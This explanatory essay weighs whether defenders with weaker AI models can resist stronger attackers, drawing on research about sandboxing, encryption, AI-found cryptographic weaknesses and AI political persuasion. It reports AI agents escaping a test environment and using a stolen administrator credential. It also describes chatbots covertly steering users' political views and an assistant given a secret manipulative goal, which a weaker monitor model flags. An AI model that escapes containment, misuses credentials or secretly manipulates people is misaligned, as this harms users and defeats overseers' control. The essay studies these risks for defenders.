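Most isolation depends on software, so it works only if the attacker can't find a flaw in that software. This makes it weaker than a missing cable, which works whatever model the attacker has. Browsers confine a website's code to a sandbox, but GLM-5.3 got past the protections in Firefox, though not those in Chrome. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment, and the PHP flaws of October let attackers into firewalls, which separate networks. Verification can bring software isolation closer to physical isolation, since a proof like the one for xv6 removes many of the flaws an attacker could use to escape.

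### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so only someone with the right key can read it. Some methods, such as AES, use one shared key. Public-key methods, including RSA and elliptic curves, let two computers agree on a key over an open connection. They also let a software maker sign an update so users can check where it came from.

An attacker who hasn't stolen the key has to solve a mathematical problem to break a public-key method. The best published attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a very common type, takes about 2^128 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need around 11 trillion years. A model that is better at finding software flaws does not speed up that calculation.

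However, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Cryptographers trust these methods because people have searched for decades without finding a shortcut good enough to break them. The one-time pad, an older method, has been proved unbreakable by any amount of computing, but it is impractical for most purposes because each message needs a new secret random key as long as the message itself.

Encryption doesn't protect data on a computer where someone is reading them, and it often leaves visible who is writing to whom.

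### How attackers get round these protections

Philipp's project shows that specifications can miss defects, and that tests can catch them without a strong model. One of his agents wrote the code that derives the keys for a secure connection, and swapped two of the inputs. Every proof passed because no specification covered the order of the inputs. The mistake appeared only when the software failed to exchange encrypted data with an existing program, OpenSSH. In another module, standard test data revealed that an encoding step was right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones.

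Proofs also rely on parts that nobody has verified. Philipp's proofs apply to the source code, so the compiler could still introduce a flaw when translating it into machine code. Correct code can also reveal a key through the time it takes to run. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided the compiler problem by verifying the machine code, but their theorem assumes that the processor behaves like their mathematical model of it. They found and fixed a bug in that model during the project. Their theorem also doesn't rule out one program secretly obtaining another's data.

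An attacker with a valid password may not need a flaw, because software that meets its specification still gives administrator access to anyone who logs in as an administrator. At Hugging Face, a proof that the login system works would not have stopped the agents from using the administrator credential they had stolen.

Staff can also let an attacker in by mistake. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches. Some protections against these mistakes don't need a strong model. For example, a hardware login key that responds only to the genuine website defeats a fake login page, however convincing the email that linked to it. But the key can't stop an attacker from persuading an employee to send the files directly.

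### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

These attacks all bypass encryption. In 2026, AI models also began to find weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed signature method, and to improve attacks on a shortened version of AES. Neither result affected systems in use.

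Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government, and they are withholding the names of the methods, the attacks and the exact dates. They wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency.

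Those standards were already being adopted because a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. The two main replacements are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. The security of both relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Governments had responded three days before the companies gave their account. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up the change immediately. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, the NSA also judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report that British officials confirmed that the discovery existed and also saw no immediate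 threat. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, and most others to take a measured approach. NIST (2026) said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to start with their most critical systems.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order earlier that year moved the US government's deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish by mid-2027, and sooner for critical systems. Rushing the change is expensive, so their schedule suggests that the people who know the details take them seriously.

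### Which methods are weak

Outsiders' best clues about the attack come from the NSA's guidance. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the guidance tells operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, some of which commonly secure websites. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that the list includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384, both of which the NSA accepts as temporary substitutes. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentions no progress in building quantum ones.

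This inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA usually recommends only one method from each family, so a method missing from its list isn't necessarily insecure. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects other hints. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was "broken", but noted that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. Cloudflare had received a briefing, and its head, Matthew Prince, advises people to assume that RSA is affected too. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

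A method can be broken in the cryptographers' sense and still be safe from most attackers. If a shortcut made the attack on a 256-bit curve a trillion times faster, the machine that needed 11 trillion years would need about 11 years. A criminal gang could not afford to attack the hospital that way, but a state with many such machines might attack a few valuable targets. Valsorda similarly reads the official phrase "immediate and widespread" as leaving room for an attack that few organisations can afford at present.

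### Whether encryption still holds against any attacker

The hospital can use encryption without a strong model, but the December findings show that the encryption's security depends partly on the attacker's model. A stronger model may find a shortcut that decades of human work missed. Verified software doesn't avoid this problem. Philipp proved that his code for X25519, a method based on a 256-bit curve, computes the right function. If Valsorda is correct, that function may no longer be secure, even though the proof is still valid.

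The post-quantum standards are stronger on present evidence, but nobody has proved them secure either. In November, Anthropic published a separate attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the attack needs a quantum computer and far more work than earlier attacks. It would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. The attack is still a theoretical advance, and the group expects others to improve it. Anthropic also looked for better attacks on the main lattice methods that run on ordinary computers and found none. A strong model's failure to break a method is useful evidence of its security, though a later model may succeed.

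Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that AI had become good at codebreaking at a fortunate time, while the world was still choosing new standards. In the best case, the methods that survive will deserve more trust. For a weaker defender, this depends on whether those with the strongest models report what they find, as the US companies did. An attacker who found the same weakness first would have kept quiet, and defenders with weaker models might never have known. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weakness, which outsiders can't determine.

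Future warnings may also be less open. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is considering security clearances for such work and a first look at any important result. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman supports the government's right to decide who sees such findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite, argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Restrictions could keep an attack from criminals for a while, but they would leave hospitals and newspapers relying on an agency with its own reasons to keep some weaknesses secret.

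A defender can prepare without knowing which encryption method is weak. Hybrid encryption combines an old method with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both. Valsorda notes that the NSA now allows a widely available hybrid it previously advised against. CIRG recommends hybrids, the highest security level each system can support, and designs that let staff replace an encryption method quickly. Much of this work is listing where each system uses encryption and installing updates, so a weaker model can help.

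The hospital should first change the methods that keep its data secret, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and a later upgrade can't protect what has already been recorded. It should then replace its digital signatures, which attackers could otherwise forge to make a malicious update look genuine. The new signatures protect the hospital only once its computers stop accepting the old ones.

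## How much a stronger model adds to mass persuasion

Encryption and isolation keep outsiders away from a hospital's data, but they don't stop persuasion, because the attacker only needs people to read or hear a message. Whether a defender with weaker AI can hold depends first on how much more persuasive the stronger model is. Even a two-month lead made an enormous difference in building exploits, but experiments on persuasion have found much smaller differences between models. Nearly all of these experiments tested one model at a time on people who heard no opposing case, so they don't measure which side would persuade more people if they heard both.

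### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion on a policy and randomly assign them to two groups. One group reads a persuasive message or talks to a chatbot that argues for the policy. The control group gets no such message, and often talks to a chatbot about something harmless. Then everyone gives their opinion again. Suppose average agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two increases, 10 percentage points, because the control group's increase came from something other than the persuasion, perhaps from thinking about the question again.

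Some studies instead report the increase in the share of people on the chatbot's side, which can be a much larger number for the same conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports both measures for one conversation, which moved average opinion by about 12 per cent of the scale's length and raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points.

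Neither measure includes the number of people a campaign reaches. Its effect on a whole population is roughly

shift in average opinion = share of people reached × effect per person × share of the effect that lasts

If 2 per cent of voters have a conversation that moves them by 10 points, and a third of that shift lasts until the vote, average opinion moves by 0.07 points. A campaign whose model is half as persuasive can match this by reaching 4 per cent of voters.

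### What a larger model adds

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. Each person in the treatment group read one message of 150 to 250 words, written by one of 24 models, about one of ten policy issues. A model of average size moved opinion by about 5.8 points. Across the whole range of sizes, a model with ten times as many parameters was about 2.9 points more persuasive, but the gains flattened near the top. Qwen1.5-7B did about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, which were then at the frontier and which the researchers assumed to be at least 40 times larger.

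The smallest models did badly mainly because their messages were often incoherent, strayed from the topic or failed to argue for the assigned side. Frontier models already avoided these faults as well as the test could measure, so they had nothing more to gain from avoiding them. The best-fitting curve predicts that a model ten times larger than the largest tested would gain less than one point.

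A chatbot can answer objections, which a leaflet can't, so a better model might have more of an advantage in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions to measure how much each added to persuasion.

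| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a single message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, apparently no larger | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, small and large open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
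| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

Larger commercial models weren't reliably more persuasive than smaller ones. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1, although the researchers believed the last two were several times larger. Developers train their models in different and mostly secret ways, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

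Tailoring messages to individuals added little. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that messages GPT-4 wrote for a particular person were no more persuasive than its general ones. An attacker with detailed files on every voter may therefore gain little from them in changing opinions, though the files could still help it choose whom to contact.

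### Facts, true and false

The most persuasive models and instructions were usually those that produced the most factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion, but accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

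Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the experiments, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than truth. A defender who sticks to true claims should therefore lose little persuasiveness per claim, but may run out of claims sooner than an attacker who doesn't care whether theirs are true.

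Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change than opinions about obscure policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The chatbots had larger effects than video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, puts the US effect at nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia), so the chatbots didn't depend on hiding their purpose.

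### Whether a trailing model loses little

If training and instructions add more than size does, a defender with a trailing model might lose very little. The best evidence for this in the *Science* experiments comes from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. It moved opinion by about 6 points without the method of picking replies and about 9 points with it, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

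The researchers first trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. Then, at each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the trained copy of GPT-4o chose the one with the highest predicted effect. The method therefore used a large commercial model as well as the small Llama model. A defender could train an open-weight model to choose the replies instead, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

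The conversations used for training may be harder to get than the model, and they are useful only with measurements of what people thought before and after. AISI, which ran much of this research, restricts the sharing of transcripts from a later experiment, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models. A company with a popular chatbot, or a state that controls one, could run such experiments on its own users. The 3.5-point gain between two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's own training, which outsiders can't copy. The stronger side may therefore have better training as well as a larger model, so the small effect of model size doesn't by itself protect the weaker side.

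### Newer models

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Velez and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a trailing model with a much newer one in a side experiment. They had DeepSeek V3.2, an older open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each argue with people about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) The weaker model had about 69 per cent of the stronger one's effect, so a campaign using it would need about 45 per cent more conversations to have the same total effect. The samples were small, and the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 0.54 standard deviations.

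Newer models can also differ a good deal in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on immigration and the minimum wage, with the models arguing against each person's existing view. The figures are increases in the share of people on the chatbot's side.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
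|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments nearly halved GPT-5's effect. That loss is larger than the average difference of about 7 points between the most and least persuasive models. The exact figures are uncertain because effects varied between issues. Still, a defender who tests several instructions on real people could plausibly make up for a weaker model, at least against an attacker who hasn't done the same.

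Chen and colleagues also found evidence that progress in AI makes chatbots more persuasive. An earlier study with Claude 3.5 had found chatbots no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In August 2025, newer models raised support on the immigration question by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a video of a person making the case. However, the conversations were much longer than the video, which lasted a minute at most.

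Much of AI's persuasive advantage over people comes from writing longer replies faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four former world champions. The models moved opinion by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the models had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, their effect fell to that of debaters who had practised against the AI for eight hours.

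A weaker model can also write 294 words in a few seconds. If volume is the main cause, most of what AI adds to a campaign is available to both sides, and going from no model to a weaker one may add more than going from a weaker model to a stronger one. The explanation isn't settled. In the 2025 conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, people didn't change their opinions more when the models used more sources and numbers, but they did when the models suggested a concrete action. The models generated their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that calls to action caused the difference.

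### From opinions to actions

An attacker may care more about what people do than what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed a real petition with their name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

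The combinations of model and instructions that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Telling models to use facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. The best way to get signatures, which was to let the model choose among all the other methods, added 23.7. Most of the gain in signatures came from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among people who didn't.

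A ranking of models by how well they change minds therefore doesn't show which would bring more supporters to a protest or a polling station. The differences between methods were fairly small, and results were similar across models. That gives some reason to think the side with the weaker model would be at little disadvantage in getting people to act, too. But signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, and a better model might have a larger advantage when acting is riskier.

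### When nobody pays people to listen

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about politics. A company that wanted to influence its users in secret would have to wait for a suitable moment. To test this, Velez and colleagues built a working chatbot service, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used between June and September 2026. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, but only where the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

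The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation at the end, with users whose chatbot had behaved normally until then, moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign added about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation added 21.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the users in the hidden campaign. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the final share to 60 per cent. But even among the users it reached, the campaign's estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of an open conversation, probably because a few sentences in a chat about something else are a weak form of argument.

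Users in the hidden campaign were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Cruder attempts are easier to spot. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the episode quickly became public.

This is the best evidence that access to people matters more than skill at arguing, since the same models were very persuasive when people agreed to talk about the subject. A stronger model might still do better, because finding a natural opening and avoiding suspicion are also skills, which ordinary persuasion tests don't measure. Velez and colleagues also restrained their chatbot and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could retrain its model to persuade users or have it favour certain sources in web searches.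 Users knew they were in a study, which may have made them more alert.

### Repetition and fake accounts

Small effects might build up over a long relationship with a chatbot. In the hidden campaign, weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, and people likely to hear more of the arguments didn't change their minds more. *Talk2AI* (2026) collected persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults over four sessions, which should help researchers study how trust and belief change with repetition.

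The effect of a single conversation mostly fades. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a frontier model starts out 4 points ahead of a trailing one and both effects fade at that rate, its lead shrinks to about 0.6 points. An attacker who wants to change an election result therefore has to keep talking to people or reach them just before they vote. A last-minute campaign gives defenders less time to respond, but the attacker must reach a great many people in a few days.

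Coordinated accounts can also influence people by making an opinion look more popular than it is. Most of the evidence on them comes from simulations. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026), 5 or 20 AI agents had no detectable effect on a simulated population, 40 had some, and 160 had the most. Opinion soon returned to where it would have been without the agents when 80 of them were removed early, but part of the change remained when they were removed later. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for campaigns with up to 100,000 agents. Such simulations can help defenders plan tests, but simulated people may be easier or harder to influence than real ones.

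Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Reddit banned the accounts after the experiment became known, and the draft paper disappeared from public view. Its results would in any case be a poor guide to how persuasive AI is to people who haven't asked for an argument.

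### What real campaigns show

McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turned to AI for election information before the midterms of November 2026, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. But politics was a small part of what people discussed with chatbots. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues show that in the last week of September, about 0.51 per cent of US conversations with Claude touched on elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included requests for advice on how to vote.

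Campaigns have also experimented with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. OpenAI has confirmed that several hostile governments used its models to build and run covert influence operations, and some operations reportedly hold two-way text conversations with members of the public.

These reports show that people use AI for persuasion, but not how many people it persuades. To measure that, somebody would have to withhold the messages from a random group of voters and compare them with the rest. A lawful campaign could do this with its own list of phone numbers. The organisers of a covert operation have no reason to share such results, so outsiders usually have to count posts, accounts and views, and a view may only mean that someone scrolled past.

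We therefore can't tell from the midterms how much a stronger model adds. The experiments suggest that a trailing model has perhaps two thirds of a frontier model's effect in conversation, and sometimes nearly all of it. The way a message reaches people can change its effect tenfold. An attacker with a mediocre model who controls the chatbot that voters already use may therefore be more dangerous than one who has the best model but no audience. A political party that expects an attack should first work out how the attacker could get voters to listen.

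## Answering a stronger persuader with weaker AI

A political party facing a more persuasive attacker can answer the attacker's messages, prepare voters before they hear them, or keep the messages from spreading. It has to know how much less effective each defense is when its own model is weaker than the attacker's.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a chatbot could weaken beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence couldn't change. The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe it and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, read each description and tried to refute it in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about something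 else. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment, and by 12.3 points more in another. The effect had not faded when the researchers asked people from the first experiment again two months later.

Later studies suggest that the effect comes mostly from the facts the AI presents. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the effect persisted when researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that short conversations also reduced belief soon after the 2024 attempts on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, when few rebuttals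 existed.

A defender who is six months behind the frontier today has a much better model than GPT-4 Turbo. But the attacker's model has also improved, and the attacker can use it to argue for false beliefs.

### The same skill in reverse

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, with the side chosen at random. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

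| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Unless the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them, so being right gave it no clear advantage in changing the average belief. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar result in one of its experiments, where human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth but AI persuaders didn't.

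Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to spread the theories by about two thirds and hardly affected its power to refute them. But a defender can't make an attacker give that instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored instructions to promote a theory, and belief fell by 14 points when people talked to it, but an attacker would choose another model. Checking each claim isn't enough either, because a persuader can mislead with true statements. In the quarter of conversations where the standard GPT-4o made the most accurate claims, its arguments for the theories still raised belief by 11.5 points.

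Refuting a theory changed what people were willing to say in public much more than promoting one did. After a refutation, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After a promotion, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues therefore think refutation may have an advantage where rival bots compete, even if it is no better at changing private beliefs. The participants only wrote mock posts, so this is still a guess about real platforms.

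The table also allows a rough comparison of unequal models. An attacker using Claude Opus 4.6 would raise belief by 23.2 points, while a defender using the standard GPT-4o, a much older model, would lower it by 12.9 points, a little over half as much. But these figures come from separate groups of people, and each person heard only one side.

### When people hear both sides

The 2026 experiments included one kind of contest, in which one AI argued for a theory and a second AI then told people that the first had misled them and refuted its false claims. In the group that had talked to GPT-4o without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correcting AI had advantages that a political party would rarely have, because it could respond to exactly what the other AI had said, it reached every person within minutes, and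 no opponent replied.

In a debate, each side can answer the other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and took questions. In another 448, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random.

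| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The lone adviser did the most damage when it argued against people who were right. Only about half of them kept their correct answer. Among people with mainstream views, a correct answer turned into a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with one adviser, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates. A defender can therefore do a lot of good just by making sure people hear an opposing case. A small study of 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), fits this. A chatbot that always disagreed changed the opinions of 59 per cent of its users, while a balanced one changed the opinions of 31 per cent.

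However, the person should do the judging, not a weak model acting for them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debates helped people correct themselves but did not help weaker models.

In these contests, both sides used the same model or two versions of it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a frontier model and a trailing one argue opposite sides to the same people. The best guide to this is older research on human arguments. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman first tested which arguments people found strong or weak. They then showed participants different mixtures of these arguments on whether a city should limit its growth and whether a hate group should be allowed to rally. Strong arguments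 on both sides largely cancelled out and left people close to the view that their own values favoured. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often. Sometimes a weak argument moved people further towards the strong one it was meant to answer.

This means the quality of a defender's best argument matters more than its model's general ability. If the weaker model can find one argument that people consider strong, much of the attacker's advantage may disappear. If it can't, repeating a poor argument may be worse than not replying. A party can check whether it has a strong argument by testing a few replies on a small group of voters before sending any out.

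The order of messages also affects how well they persuade. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the earlier one had faded, but those who had formed a firm opinion at the start tended to keep it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that the second speaker had an advantage when AI debaters took turns. So a defender with a weaker model gains by speaking last, but an attacker who acts just before a vote leaves the defender no time to reply.

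There is little evidence on what happens when both sides keep escalating. *Polarization by Design* (2025) mathematically models two rival elites who can each reshape public opinion when in power. Dividing the public evenly makes it easy for the rival to win opinion back later, so a leader who expects to lose power may prefer to push opinion firmly to one side. The model doesn't specify how persuasive either side's AI has to be. Rahman and colleagues' debates lasted only three rounds, and neither side could improve its model or find new listeners between rounds.

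### A weaker model that warns the user

One experiment set a weaker model against a stronger one, but the weaker model advised the person instead of arguing the other side. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions, such as whom to hire or where to invest, with help from an AI assistant running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In two of the four, the assistant had a secret goal, such as getting the person to choose the weaker candidate. For some participants, the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. It couldn't block or change anything the assistant wrote.

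The assistant reached its secret goal 65.4 per cent of the time without the warnings and 30.4 per cent with them. But when the assistant was honest, people made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often with the warnings, partly because the weaker model wrongly flagged a fair discussion of two candidates as manipulation.

Wachowiak and colleagues then varied the strength of the warning model in thousands of simulated conversations, with AI models playing the people.

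| Model giving the warnings | Persuader reached its goal |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| As strong as the persuader | 10.8% |

The weak model provided almost 90% as much protection as the strongest one. This is good evidence for Buterin's proposal of a loyal personal AI. It is easier to spot pressure in an argument than to come up with a better argument.

The result may not carry over to politics. In the experiment, the warning model could check the assistant's advice against the candidates' records or the funds' expected returns, but most political questions have no such reference to check against. Nobody had trained the persuader to get past the warnings, either. The simulated people's decisions were also poor predictors of real people's decisions. A helper that gives in can also do harm. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a second AI agent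 first argued against a persuader, and people tended to go along once that agent was persuaded.

### Preparing people in advance

Defenders can warn people about AI persuasion without using a model. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some people a short note before they talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. The note explained that people can instruct such models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the note reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48 per cent, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no measurable additional effect. The note didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI in general.

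Orchinik and Rand measured opinions right after the conversation, so their study doesn't show whether a warning still works a month later. The wording probably matters too. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested labels that stated only that an AI had written a message. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no detectable difference. People seem to resist more when told that a message may be one-sided than when told that an AI wrote it.

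Warnings could also weaken the defender's own chatbot. But in *Just the Facts*, refutations of conspiracy theories worked even when people knew the AI's purpose. If that holds generally, a platform could warn people about every persuasive chatbot and weaken one-sided political persuasion more than factual correction. No experiment has yet tested both under the same warning.

Prebunking goes further than a warning by refuting a particular false claim before people meet it. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 5,432 registered US voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote material refuting rumours about voter fraud or faulty voter rolls, which the voters received as an article or through a chatbot. They then read real published articles that spread the rumours.

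The prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with a control group. About a week later, after the election, the difference was 0.20. People who had read about one topic also believed rumours about the other less, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. The effect on confidence in the national election was smaller, at 0.16 points, and no longer distinguishable from zero after the vote.

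These effects are far smaller than those of the conversations about conspiracy theories, but prebunking is cheap and doesn't need a strong model. Articles lowered belief in the rumours about as well as chatbots did, although too few people received articles to rule out a modest difference. A party could have people check one article carefully and then send it to every voter. It would have to guess which rumours are coming, and a stronger attacker may invent one that nobody expected. But prebunking also had an effect on rumours that the material never mentioned, which suggests that it can help somewhat even when the guess is wrong.

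### Limits on detecting machine text

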